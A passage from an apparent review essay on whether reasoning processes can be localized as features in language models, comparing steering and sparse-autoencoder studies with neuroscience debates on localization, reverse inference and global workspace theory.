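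Steering had little effect on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test. Llama 3.1 8B went from 28.7% to 28.2% and Llama 3.3 70B from 41.9% to 44.9%. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, because chain-of-thought prompting didn't help either. It cut the larger Llama's score to 19.7%, worse than guessing. A limit on answer length may explain this. The larger Llama's chains of thought averaged 495 tokens, and Qwen3 4B's averaged 510 with almost no variation, which suggests that many were cut off at about 512 tokens before reaching an answer. Steering did help a reasoning model that wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question, raising its GPQA score from 34.3% to 41.4%.

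A length limit can't explain the Llama results, however, because the steered answers averaged fewer than 50 tokens. The feature that starts step-by-step work on school mathematics seldom produced much step-by-step work on these questions.

### Starting the work and doing it

He and colleagues call the Llama feature a reasoning-mode signal, and their data fit this description much better than the idea that the feature carries out the reasoning. The intervention adds the same direction for every problem, as a function vector does, so the direction can't contain a particular problem's numbers or steps. The model does the arithmetic in later forward passes, which the researchers didn't alter.

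The timing is also consistent with a feature that switches reasoning on. The feature's natural activity peaks early in an answer and then fades, and steering with it loses most of its effect if it starts even slightly later. A feature that carried out the reasoning should be active while the reasoning takes place. The feature's strength also had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.02 with a chain-of-thought prompt and −0.06 without), whereas one would expect a feature that carried out the reasoning to be stronger when the model gets the answer right. Steering adds less when the prompt already asks for steps, raising the smaller Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 84.1% and the larger one's from 96.1% to 96.5%.

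It is less clear that the model normally uses this feature to start reasoning. On 200 problems, the feature's peak strength in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with a direct one. The standard deviation with the chain-of-thought prompt was 0.41, about four times the average. Strength can't be negative, so the feature was probably at or near zero in most of the chain-of-thought answers, even though the model still reasoned in them.

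Other features can evidently do the same job. He and colleagues made separate lists of 25 candidate features from GSM8K, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles. Any two lists shared only 4 to 11 features (0.09 to 0.28 of the distinct features in the two lists combined). Yet features chosen on GPQA also raised accuracy on GSM8K and on the puzzles, so if there is a step-by-step mode, several different features seem able to switch it on.

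To test whether the feature only tracks the style of step-by-step writing, He and colleagues asked the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without calculating anything, and then answer it. The feature was less active on these imitations than with direct prompting. Prompts to think carefully or explain the answer activated it at least as much as prompts asking for steps. So the feature doesn't simply respond to these connecting words or to a long answer.

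### The missing control for suppression

If the features matter to ordinary reasoning, suppressing them should damage it. He et al. asked Qwen3 4B for a chain of thought and suppressed the top 25 candidate features throughout the prompt and the answer. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic puzzles. The GSM8K answers got longer, averaging 479 tokens compared with 421 before.

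One would expect this if the model still wrote out steps but the steps no longer helped. However, He and colleagues steered with random features but report no experiment in which they suppressed them. Suppressing very active features may commonly lead to long answers with poor results, since *Thinking vs. NoThinking* reports much the same for features that the researchers hadn't chosen for starting a chain of thought.

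The experiment is also weak evidence about the single Llama feature, because it used a different model and intervened on 25 features at every token rather than one feature at the first token. Suppressing 25 equally active features chosen at random would show how much of the damage is specific to the candidate features.

### Perhaps the first word is enough

A simpler explanation is that steering changes the first word of the answer, and that word leads the model to write out its reasoning. He et al. show that without steering, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first tokens on GSM8K were ones that begin an answer, such as "$" or "16". With steering, the most likely was "Let". Once "Let" is part of the text the model is continuing, an explanation usually follows.

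Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case where one word accounts for most of the benefit of a single steering vector. They trained the vector with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and left the model's own weights unchanged. When they put the vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its answers with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

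A vector in the last layer can only affect the choice of the next token. He and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32, which leaves later layers to process the change, so the opening word may matter less in their experiment. But they don't report what happens when they insert "Let" without steering. Their test with imitation reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because an answer that starts by restating the problem may well begin with another word.

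### Switches used partway through

A mode feature could also act later, by making a model check a result or try another approach. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this with feature 30939 in an SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They looked for features that are mostly active in conversation and near the start of a sentence, and from these chose one that marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", because surprise often signals a change of perspective in human conversation.

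They tested it on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the feature at every token raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also checked its work about six more times per answer and backtracked more often. Random conversational features helped much less, and random features of other kinds helped even less.

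Feature 30939 responds to a kind of expression and changes how the model works, so it is a good candidate for being both a cue feature and a mode feature. But steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the unsteered model seems to depend little on the feature. It is active on roughly one token in 6,000 of general text, whereas the experiment kept it on throughout. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether inserting "Oh!" by hand would produce the same gain. In their statistical model, behaviours such as verification explain only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy.

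Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE on one activation per step of written reasoning. They had GPT-5 label steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or other, and found the features most active on each kind. They averaged the directions of the features specific to reflection into one vector. Without steering, a small reasoning model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps on competition problems. Steering with the vector at four strengths changed the average to 58.6, 73.6, 131.0 and 166.9. The vector came from mathematics but had a similar effect on science questions.

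The figure of 73.6 comes from removing the component along the vector at the end of each step. About four-fifths of the reflection remained, so the vector seems to adjust how much the model reflects, but reflection doesn't require it. Zhang and colleagues also intervened in the model's final layer, so, as with the "To" vector, they could directly change only the next token. Any effect on the rest of a step had to come through the text. A smooth response to steering could therefore occur even if the vector only makes words like "Wait" more likely.

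Another vector, chosen to make the model's predictions more confident, cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one problem in 30, so much of the reflection apparently made no difference to the answer.

### Deciding when to switch

If a model has switches for checking, backtracking and so on, something has to determine when to use each one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) separates the switches from the timing of their use by combining a base model with a "thinking" model, a version of the base model trained to reason at length. Some of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning.

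They first trained a very small SAE on the thinking model's sentences, usually with 5 to 15 features, each standing for a category of reasoning step. They then trained a new steering vector in the base model for each category. They didn't steer with the SAE features themselves because an SAE finds directions that account for variation in activations, and those directions don't necessarily affect the model's behavior.

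The base model then writes the answer while the thinking model processes the same text. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE identifies a category from the thinking model's activation, and the base model receives the vector for that category. One base model with 32 billion parameters solved 69.5% of GSM8K problems alone and 95.5% with these vectors, compared with 97.2% for its thinking version. On a harder set, the three figures were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. On average, the method recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking models when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was distilled.

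For the first group, the method steered only about 5–12% of tokens. This is less remarkable than it sounds because the two models agree on all the others, so copying the thinking model's choice wherever they disagree would reproduce its whole answer. But a handful of vectors can't specify which number or symbol comes next, so the base model must still work out much of the answer itself. The choice of category matters too. In the two pairs tested, picking categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did alone.

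These results suggest that a direction can start a kind of step that the base model can already carry out. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), reports that adding or subtracting vectors makes backtracking more or less frequent in distilled models. But the order and timing of the steps come from the thinking model, which has to reassess the situation at each disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that this coordination is hard to break down into single linear features. If so, a dictionary might contain features that switch on checking and backtracking but none for the reasoning that uses them.

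### What leads to "Wait"

Backtracking seems the most likely of these steps to depend on an internal signal, such as one that marks a doubtful result. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) looks for the cause of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It uses an adapter, a set of transcoders that learn how reasoning training changed the model's MLPs. The adapter runs beside the base model's MLPs and adds the difference to their output, so every feature in it reflects something that training altered.

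In one problem, the model had to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. The model found both values, correctly gave their sum as 70, and then wrote "Wait".

Hu and colleagues traced this "Wait" with an attribution graph. It depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words, which received input from features active on the fixed formatting tokens around every prompt. The "70" had no meaningful influence, and the graph contained no features for checking an answer or being uncertain. The researchers found similar graphs elsewhere, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

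The model apparently wrote "Wait" without having found anything wrong with 70. If it checked 70 at all, it did so afterward. But the adapter covers only changes to the MLPs, so the graph could miss a check that depends on changes in attention. In other experiments, steering a model's confidence changed how likely it was to backtrack, so hesitation may have more than one cause.

Interventions support the graph. Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the formatting. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. They also added the features to a version of the model that had the base model's MLPs and almost never hesitated. Adding only the formatting features produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, adding only the hesitation features produced 1.5,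 and adding both produced 8.2. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

The formatting features seem to act as a mode signal that stays available throughout the answer and makes the hesitation features more effective. Neither group does any checking, and there are thousands of features in all. Removing them left accuracy unchanged on three of four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, so hesitation may help on hard problems even if it often achieves nothing.

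### Why the cue-word results don't conflict

He and colleagues kept only features that changed how well the model performed. Ma and colleagues, who found no genuine reasoning feature among hundreds of candidates, chose features by their activity on written reasoning, so the two results need not conflict.

The texts that Ma and colleagues used also never put the model at the start of its own answer, which is when the Llama feature is most active. And Ma and colleagues tested whether a feature reliably indicates that a text contains reasoning. A feature that switches reasoning on doesn't have to do this, because it can start the reasoning and then be inactive for the rest of the solution.

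Even the steering results are compatible. The model that Ma and colleagues tested on competition mathematics was probably already reasoning, judging by its score without steering, and He and colleagues found that steering adds little when a model is already doing so. Neither group saw much benefit on GPQA.

The two groups may have found closely related features. Many of the candidates that Ma and colleagues rejected respond to openings such as "Let's break down", and the Llama feature makes "Let" the most likely first word. That feature could be a mode feature, a cue feature for such openings, or both. No one has yet run both sets of tests on it.

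### Testing both claims on one feature

Steering at the first token changes which word the model writes. It also alters the activation at that position, which can still affect later tokens through attention. An experiment could separate these effects by steering Llama 3.1 8B with the same feature on GSM8K while fixing the first word. "Let" would lead into an explanation, while "The" would fit a bare answer such as "The answer is 18".

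The table shows the predictions, where "high" means close to the 73% that He and colleagues found with steering and "low" means close to the 25% without it.

| Steering | First word | If only the word matters | If only the internal change matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "The" | Low | Low |
| No | "Let" | High | Low |
| Yes | "The" | Low | High |
| Yes | "Let" | High | High |

Researchers can use the same runs to test whether this is a cue feature. Without steering, they would measure the feature's strength just after writing "Let", and compare it with the strength on sentences that need no reasoning, such as "Let me know when the parcel arrives". If the feature is equally active on both, it fails the test that Ma and colleagues set. They would then suppress it on the mathematics problems, starting at the word "Let". If the model stops working in steps, the feature is both cue and mode,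 because it responds to the word and helps start the reasoning.

Each intervention, including the suppression, needs a comparison with random features of similar strength, and the model needs enough tokens to finish its answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance would rarely move a score by more than about three points, far less than the 49 points that steering added.

A mixed result seems most likely. If writing "Let" without steering gave 60% accuracy, the word alone would produce 35.5 of the 48.8 points, or 73%, much like "To" in the experiment by Sinii and colleagues. If steering with "The" also gave 60%, the word and the internal change would each be enough to start most of the reasoning. Blocking only one of them could then leave accuracy almost unchanged, and a researcher who did only that could wrongly conclude that the blocked one plays no part.

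## What brain science learned about localizing mental processes

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether mental processes have their own places in the brain long before sparse autoencoders existed. They have found cells and regions for particular contents, such as a person or a face, more easily than for processes such as reasoning. Much as researchers now do with features, they look for a part that is active during a task or study what stops working when a part is damaged.

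### Cells for people and patterns for objects

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. It holds that a small selection of active neurons, out of a very large number, represents what a person perceives at any moment, and that each stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Sparse dictionaries rest on a similar assumption, but their units are directions rather than single cells.

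The best-known evidence for cells like these came in 2005 from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues. They recorded from neurons in people with epilepsy, using electrodes that doctors had implanted to find where the seizures began. One neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it responded to the same thing in pictures and in text. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

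Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that the brain has one cell per person. They could record from only a few neurons and show each patient only a few pictures, so if only one cell in the whole brain responded to Halle Berry, they would almost certainly have missed it. Many cells probably respond to each person, and each cell probably responds to several people or things.

Contents can also be spread over a wide area. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats, chairs and other objects during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates the activity of small blocks of brain tissue from changes in blood oxygen. They could identify the kind of object from the pattern of activity across part of the visual system. Accuracy barely fell when they left out the places that responded most strongly to that kind. Like a successful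 probe in a language model, this result shows that the information is available in the weaker responses, but it doesn't show that the brain uses it there.

Some neurons can't be labelled with a single stimulus or task. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that saw two pictures in sequence. After a delay, the monkeys did one of two tasks: they either indicated whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the original pictures in order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular task, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

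Such neurons are useful for the same reason that a network needs two units to detect when exactly one of two properties is present. A later neuron can't detect this from a weighted sum of a and b. But if a third neuron, c, is active only when both are present, a weighted sum is enough:

a + b − 2c

Mixed selectivity increases the number of independent ways in which the population's activity can vary, and so the number of distinctions a later neuron can draw, such as whether exactly one of two properties is present. In the monkeys Rigotti and colleagues studied, activity varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the neurons' nonlinear responses to combinations from the analysis. If they had kept only the neurons they could label, they would have missed the part of the activity that best predicted success.

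### From an active region to a process

Imaging studies often go further and name regions after processes. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), the psychologist William Uttal argued that this repeats the mistake of the phrenologists, who assigned traits such as benevolence to bumps on the skull. His objection is partly about psychology, because a process can't be located if it isn't a real unit. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) quote a complaint that psychological constructs are "invented ad lib and ad hoc". "Planning" could be such a construct, covering several processes that have little in common.

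Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined a common argument that he called reverse inference, which infers a mental process from activity in a brain region. For example, if a task activates a region that was active in earlier studies of language, someone might conclude that the task involves language. The activity can be evidence for that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because other processes may activate the same region. Poldrack worked out how strong this evidence is when the region is Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech.

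He used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons and counted how many reported activity in a 20-millimetre cube in that area:

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose a researcher initially gives even odds that a new task involves language, and then sees activity in the area. By Bayes' theorem, the probability becomes:

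(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The activity raises the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1, which Poldrack calls positive but relatively weak evidence. The same activity would leave a surprising claim unlikely. If the researcher had started at 10%, it would raise the probability only to 20%.

A smaller region gives better evidence. A 4-millimetre cube raises the odds by a factor of 4.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 82%, while a 40-millimetre cube raises the odds by a factor of only 1.7. The database's categories were as broad as "language" and "reasoning", so we can learn little from these figures about any specific process.

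The anterior cingulate cortex is an example of how such a label can go wrong. Early studies found that this region responds to conflict, such as having to choose between competing responses. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict, until others showed that effort activates the same area without any conflict. The same article argues that rejecting every such reverse inference would be too pessimistic. One constructive response is to combine many studies and predict the mental process from activity across the whole brain, as *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does.

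Poldrack points out that reverse inference has the same limits with any kind of observable data, which would include feature activity. How strongly an active "backtracking" feature indicates backtracking depends on how often the feature is active without it, so tests that insert cue words into ordinary text are useful.

### What to call a region

In a typical imaging study, researchers subtract the activity in a control task from the activity in the task of interest, so the label they give a region depends on the control they chose. One region on the underside of the left temporal lobe is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, and some researchers concluded that the region identifies the visual forms of words. But words differ from checkerboards in many other ways, such as having meanings and pronunciations.

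Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2005) argued that a region's label should explain its responses in every task that activates it. The region known as the visual word form area also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch, so they suggested that its function is to integrate sensory and motor information. This label fits more of the evidence but is much less specific about what the region does. Researchers who find a feature by comparing mathematical reasoning with ordinary web pages face the same choice. They can name the feature after that comparison, or look for a description that also fits everything else that activates it.

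Few brain regions are active in only a narrow range of mental tasks. *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions* (Anderson and Pessoa, 2011) sorted 1,138 experiments into 11 domains, including language, vision, emotion and reasoning, and divided the brain into 78 large regions. If a region were equally active in all domains, each would account for one-eleventh of its activations, or 9%. On average, a region's most common domain accounted for 29%, about three times as much. In the left inferior temporal cortex, for example, language made up 34% of the activations, while reasoning and two kinds of memory made up 12% each.

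The average rose to about 40% in 595 smaller regions, but only two of these were active in a single domain. Even this may overstate how specialised the regions are, because each was activated by only about 11 experiments on average, and regions with more experiments tended to be active in a wider range of domains.

Each region could still have a specific function. Anderson's theory of neural reuse holds that the brain uses the same regions in many different combinations, and a region could perform one operation that tasks in many domains require. The feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 would fit this description, since it performs one specific operation but is active on texts about very different topics. Anderson and Pessoa note that many researchers would find it more natural to say that the same circuit performs different operations in different circumstances.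 We can't tell which reading is right by counting the domains in which a region is active.

The multiple-demand network, described by John Duncan, is a set of areas, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. A researcher who compared hard and easy versions of only one kind of task, such as arithmetic or memory, could wrongly conclude that these areas are specific to it. Duncan proposes that they help divide a complex task into parts and focus on each part in turn. If so, they have a general role in reasoning, but much of the processing specific to arithmetic or language still takes place elsewhere.

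Researchers also looked for where in the brain moral judgment occurs, though it is at least as abstract as reasoning. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* quotes an acknowledgment that many brain areas contribute to moral judgment, "although none is devoted specifically to it."

### The case for localization

Supporters of localization have a good reply to the figures for Broca's area. Its parts lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging over people can blur two specialized areas into one unspecialized one. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) therefore located each person's language areas separately, by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of nonsense words. Most of these areas responded little or not at all when the same people did other tasks, including arithmetic, working memory tasks and listening to music. In 2012 Fedorenko, Duncan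 and Nancy Kanwisher found that Broca's area contains a language-selective part next to a part of the multiple-demand network.

A sparse dictionary that is too small might blur neighbouring features in much the same way. But the research on language mainly succeeded in localizing a domain. Within the language areas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) found no part that responded to grammar but not to word meaning.

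Brain damage provides the strongest evidence that processes themselves are separable. A patient called H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events after surgeons removed most of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. Another patient, K.F., had damage elsewhere and showed the opposite pattern, with very poor immediate recall but fairly normal long-term learning. Either patient alone might only show that one test is harder than the other, but a difference in difficulty can't explain both patients' results, which together are called a double dissociation.

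The conclusion is that the two abilities depend on partly different tissue. It doesn't follow that the damaged tissue performed the ability that was lost. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) illustrated this by applying neuroscientists' methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They disabled one transistor at a time while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games, which gives a perfect double dissociation between games. But each of those transistors only helps carry out some small operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others didn't.

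Experiments that suppress features in a language model have the same weakness.

Imaging can still help test theories without labeling any region. Henson (2006) calls this forward inference. Suppose one theory holds that two tasks use the same processes, and a rival holds that one task needs an extra process. Qualitatively different patterns of activity in the two tasks would support the rival. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that the method needs only the weak assumption that the same process doesn't use different regions within the experiment. It also notes that both theories could be wrong. Page, in *What can’t functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, makes the more basic objection that many psychological theories make no predictions about brain activity.

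### Connected cells or moving populations

Neuroscientists also disagree about what an explanation of a mental process should look like. David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two views, the Sherringtonian and the Hopfieldian. Both researchers spoke at a 2023 CCN conference session on whether the views can be combined, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

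The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between nerve cells. On this view, neuroscientists explain thinking by finding out what individual neurons compute and how they signal one another. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who modelled memories as stable patterns of activity in a whole network. On this view, the activity of a population of neurons is described as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and computation is the movement of that point or a transformation from one space to another.

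A much-studied experiment shows the difference. A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. In the Sherringtonian account, some neurons in one brain area respond to leftward motion and others to rightward motion. Neurons in a second area add up the difference between the two groups' activity over time, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. In the Hopfieldian account, the combined activity of a population of neurons moves through a space of possible activity patterns towards one choice or the other.

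Many neurons in the second area don't show the gradual build-up individually, but their combined activity does. This seems to favour the Hopfieldian account, but Sherringtonians can accept population activity as long as they can explain it by the cells and their connections. They can also point to grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around and seem to have a clear role in navigation. Hopfieldians answer that these cells matter only because of their place in the population. Much of the dispute is about whether the cells and their connections explain the population activity or the other way around.

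Sherringtonians treat a process as a circuit and Hopfieldians treat it as a movement, so neither view makes it a single item. The items that are easiest to name, such as leftward motion, are what the circuit works on or the positions the movement passes through.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the Hopfieldian criticism to sparse autoencoders. Because an SAE penalises the features at each token separately, its training assumes in effect that the features present at one token are unrelated to those present earlier. In the language models studied, the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activation. The paper proposes a method that splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new. The predictable part changes slowly and can mark the boundaries between events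 in a story. It may suit processes that last for many tokens better than a list of features for each token, although marking event boundaries falls well short of finding a process such as planning.

### A global workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, separates contents from processes. It holds that many specialised processors do most of the brain's work, mostly on their own and without awareness. Information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors.

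Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with what the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h would change the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

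J = average of (change in final activation / change in h)

Combining this matrix J with the model's last step, which turns an activation into scores for words, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

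One experiment used passages in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one and gave the model different tasks:

| Task | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish, as before |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Still correctly detects an inserted French sentence |

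Across eight passages in various languages, the first two kinds of task followed the exchange almost every time, and the last two were largely unaffected. The model must therefore use the passage's language in some other way when it simply continues the text.

Other tests changed the intermediate results the model used to answer two-step questions. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but 6 when the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". Such exchanges worked on 70% of 50 questions. To check whether the J-space was special, the researchers also represented each intermediate result with a probe and split the probe into two parts. Exchanging the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, although that part made up only about 10–15% of the probe. Exchanging the rest changed the answer as predicted on 28%, and on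 only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

A broadcast result should also be available for many purposes. The same exchange of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider set of 192 trials, such exchanges worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model's working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the corresponding word.

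Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments were almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps. But like the transistor whose removal stops *Donkey Kong*, the removed directions need not perform the reasoning. They include intermediate results such as "spider", which the model needs in order to work out how many legs the animal has.

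The J-space contains more than objects and numbers. When researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange", but also "thinking" and "imagine". In another test, the model had to either repeat an earlier choice or switch, and the lens showed words for the right strategy. Swapping the two strategies' representations reversed the choice. The model can therefore represent a way of acting and use that representation, much as it uses the direction for antonyms. The word "thinking" is weaker evidence, since it may only describe what the model is doing.

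The method is better at finding contents than processes. The lens has one direction per token, so it can miss a process that has no one-word name. It also gives an unordered list, which doesn't show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related. Gurnee and colleagues haven't worked out what brings a representation into the J-space, although this selection is one of the most important processes in the theory.

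Some of the J-space's properties may also come from the lens. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens preferentially finds what they call coherent features. They take no position on whether these features form a workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) cautions that intervening on a candidate workspace in a large model leaves other pathways open. It therefore tests the idea on a small network built so that one part can get a missing fact only through the broadcast.

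### How far the comparison goes

Researchers can read every activation and weight in a language model, rerun the same input and change one thing at a time. Neuroscientists have less access to the brain, since an fMRI measurement combines the activity of very many neurons and the damage from a stroke doesn't match the divisions a theory proposes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the experiment of exchanging conscious contents "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Better access makes some of the older mistakes easier to avoid, because researchers can test a feature on millions of texts instead of a few hundred experiments. It doesn't prevent all of them, since Jonas and Kording had complete access to their microprocessor and their methods still wrongly suggested that some transistors were dedicated to particular games.

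Biological neurons also differ from artificial ones. Recordings from human brain tissue show that some neurons can individually detect when exactly one of two inputs is active, which a single ReLU unit can't do. A single biological neuron might therefore carry out somewhat more of a process than a single artificial one can.

Brains can also keep a thought active by passing signals around loops. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, although Dehaene and Naccache note that its successive layers, and the text it writes and reads back, may partly make up for this. They also compare the capacity of the J-space with that of human working memory, which typically holds three or four items. The J-space can have about 25 directions active at once, but many of these correspond to related words. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space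 at any point.

The most important difference for localization is that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Dehaene and Naccache's version of the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons that have long connections and are concentrated in certain parts of the brain. The J-space's directions use the same units that carry everything else the model represents, so researchers can remove "Spanish" from an activation without disabling a single neuron. No brain injury could do that, so evidence from patients could not test whether a process depends on a direction rather than a place.

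## Which unit of analysis suits which level of description

Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree partly because they describe the brain at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

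When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the computational description is simply that it outputs the sum of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, one path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit, and the model combines the two. The implementation consists of the neurons, attention heads and weights involved. (Computer chips are lower still, but researchers can usually ignore them because the network would give the same answer on different chips.)

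The algorithmic level includes both representations and steps, and a list of active features mostly describes the representations. Comparing the lists at successive layers may not reveal the steps, because a feature for 4 at one layer and a feature for 16 at the next could come from squaring, multiplying by 4 or adding 12.

The list is also a good description of the representations only if its items match ones that the network uses.

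### Grading claims about features

In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the kind of evidence each claim needs. The grades concern how much a researcher has established about a feature, whereas "cue" and "mode" are roles the feature might have. The table applies the grades to a feature for "B is 7" in the problem A = 1 + B, B = 5 + 2.

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
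| 1. Representation | The activation contains some information about the property | A probe predicts B better than guessing |
| 2. Accessibility | A particular kind of decoder can read the property to a stated accuracy | A weighted sum gives B with little error |
| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the network's own direction | The direction stands for B, not a mixture of B and something else |
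| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activation | The model still answers 8 |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed | Replacing 7 with 3 makes the later step produce 4 |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it | It predicts which wrong answer follows when a later part fails |

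A claim can hold at a later level and fail at an earlier one. For example, Lewis Smith imagines a dictionary of nine coloured shapes that could rebuild every activation, and so pass as a substitute, without containing the six directions the model uses.

The second level depends on the decoder. Suppose a network stores two properties, a and b, in a single number, h = a − b. A decoder with a ReLU can read a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h), and it makes a mistake only when both are present. If each is independently present 5% of the time, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variation in each property. The best linear decoder accounts for only 50%, however rare the properties are. A linear probe's poor performance at detecting planning is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains no information about planning.

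Few claims about reasoning features get beyond the fifth level. Steering Llama 3.1 8B into working step by step is evidence of a causal effect, but it doesn't let us predict much about how the model will then solve a problem.

An Anthropic experiment that Shi and colleagues describe suggests why the sixth level is hard to reach with features alone. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five transcoder features that were active on similar texts but had different effects. A language model had to pick the feature in each group that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each feature. Its predictions improved but were still poor, at 0.381, when it was also given the later features each one was connected to.

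### Features that change with the dictionary

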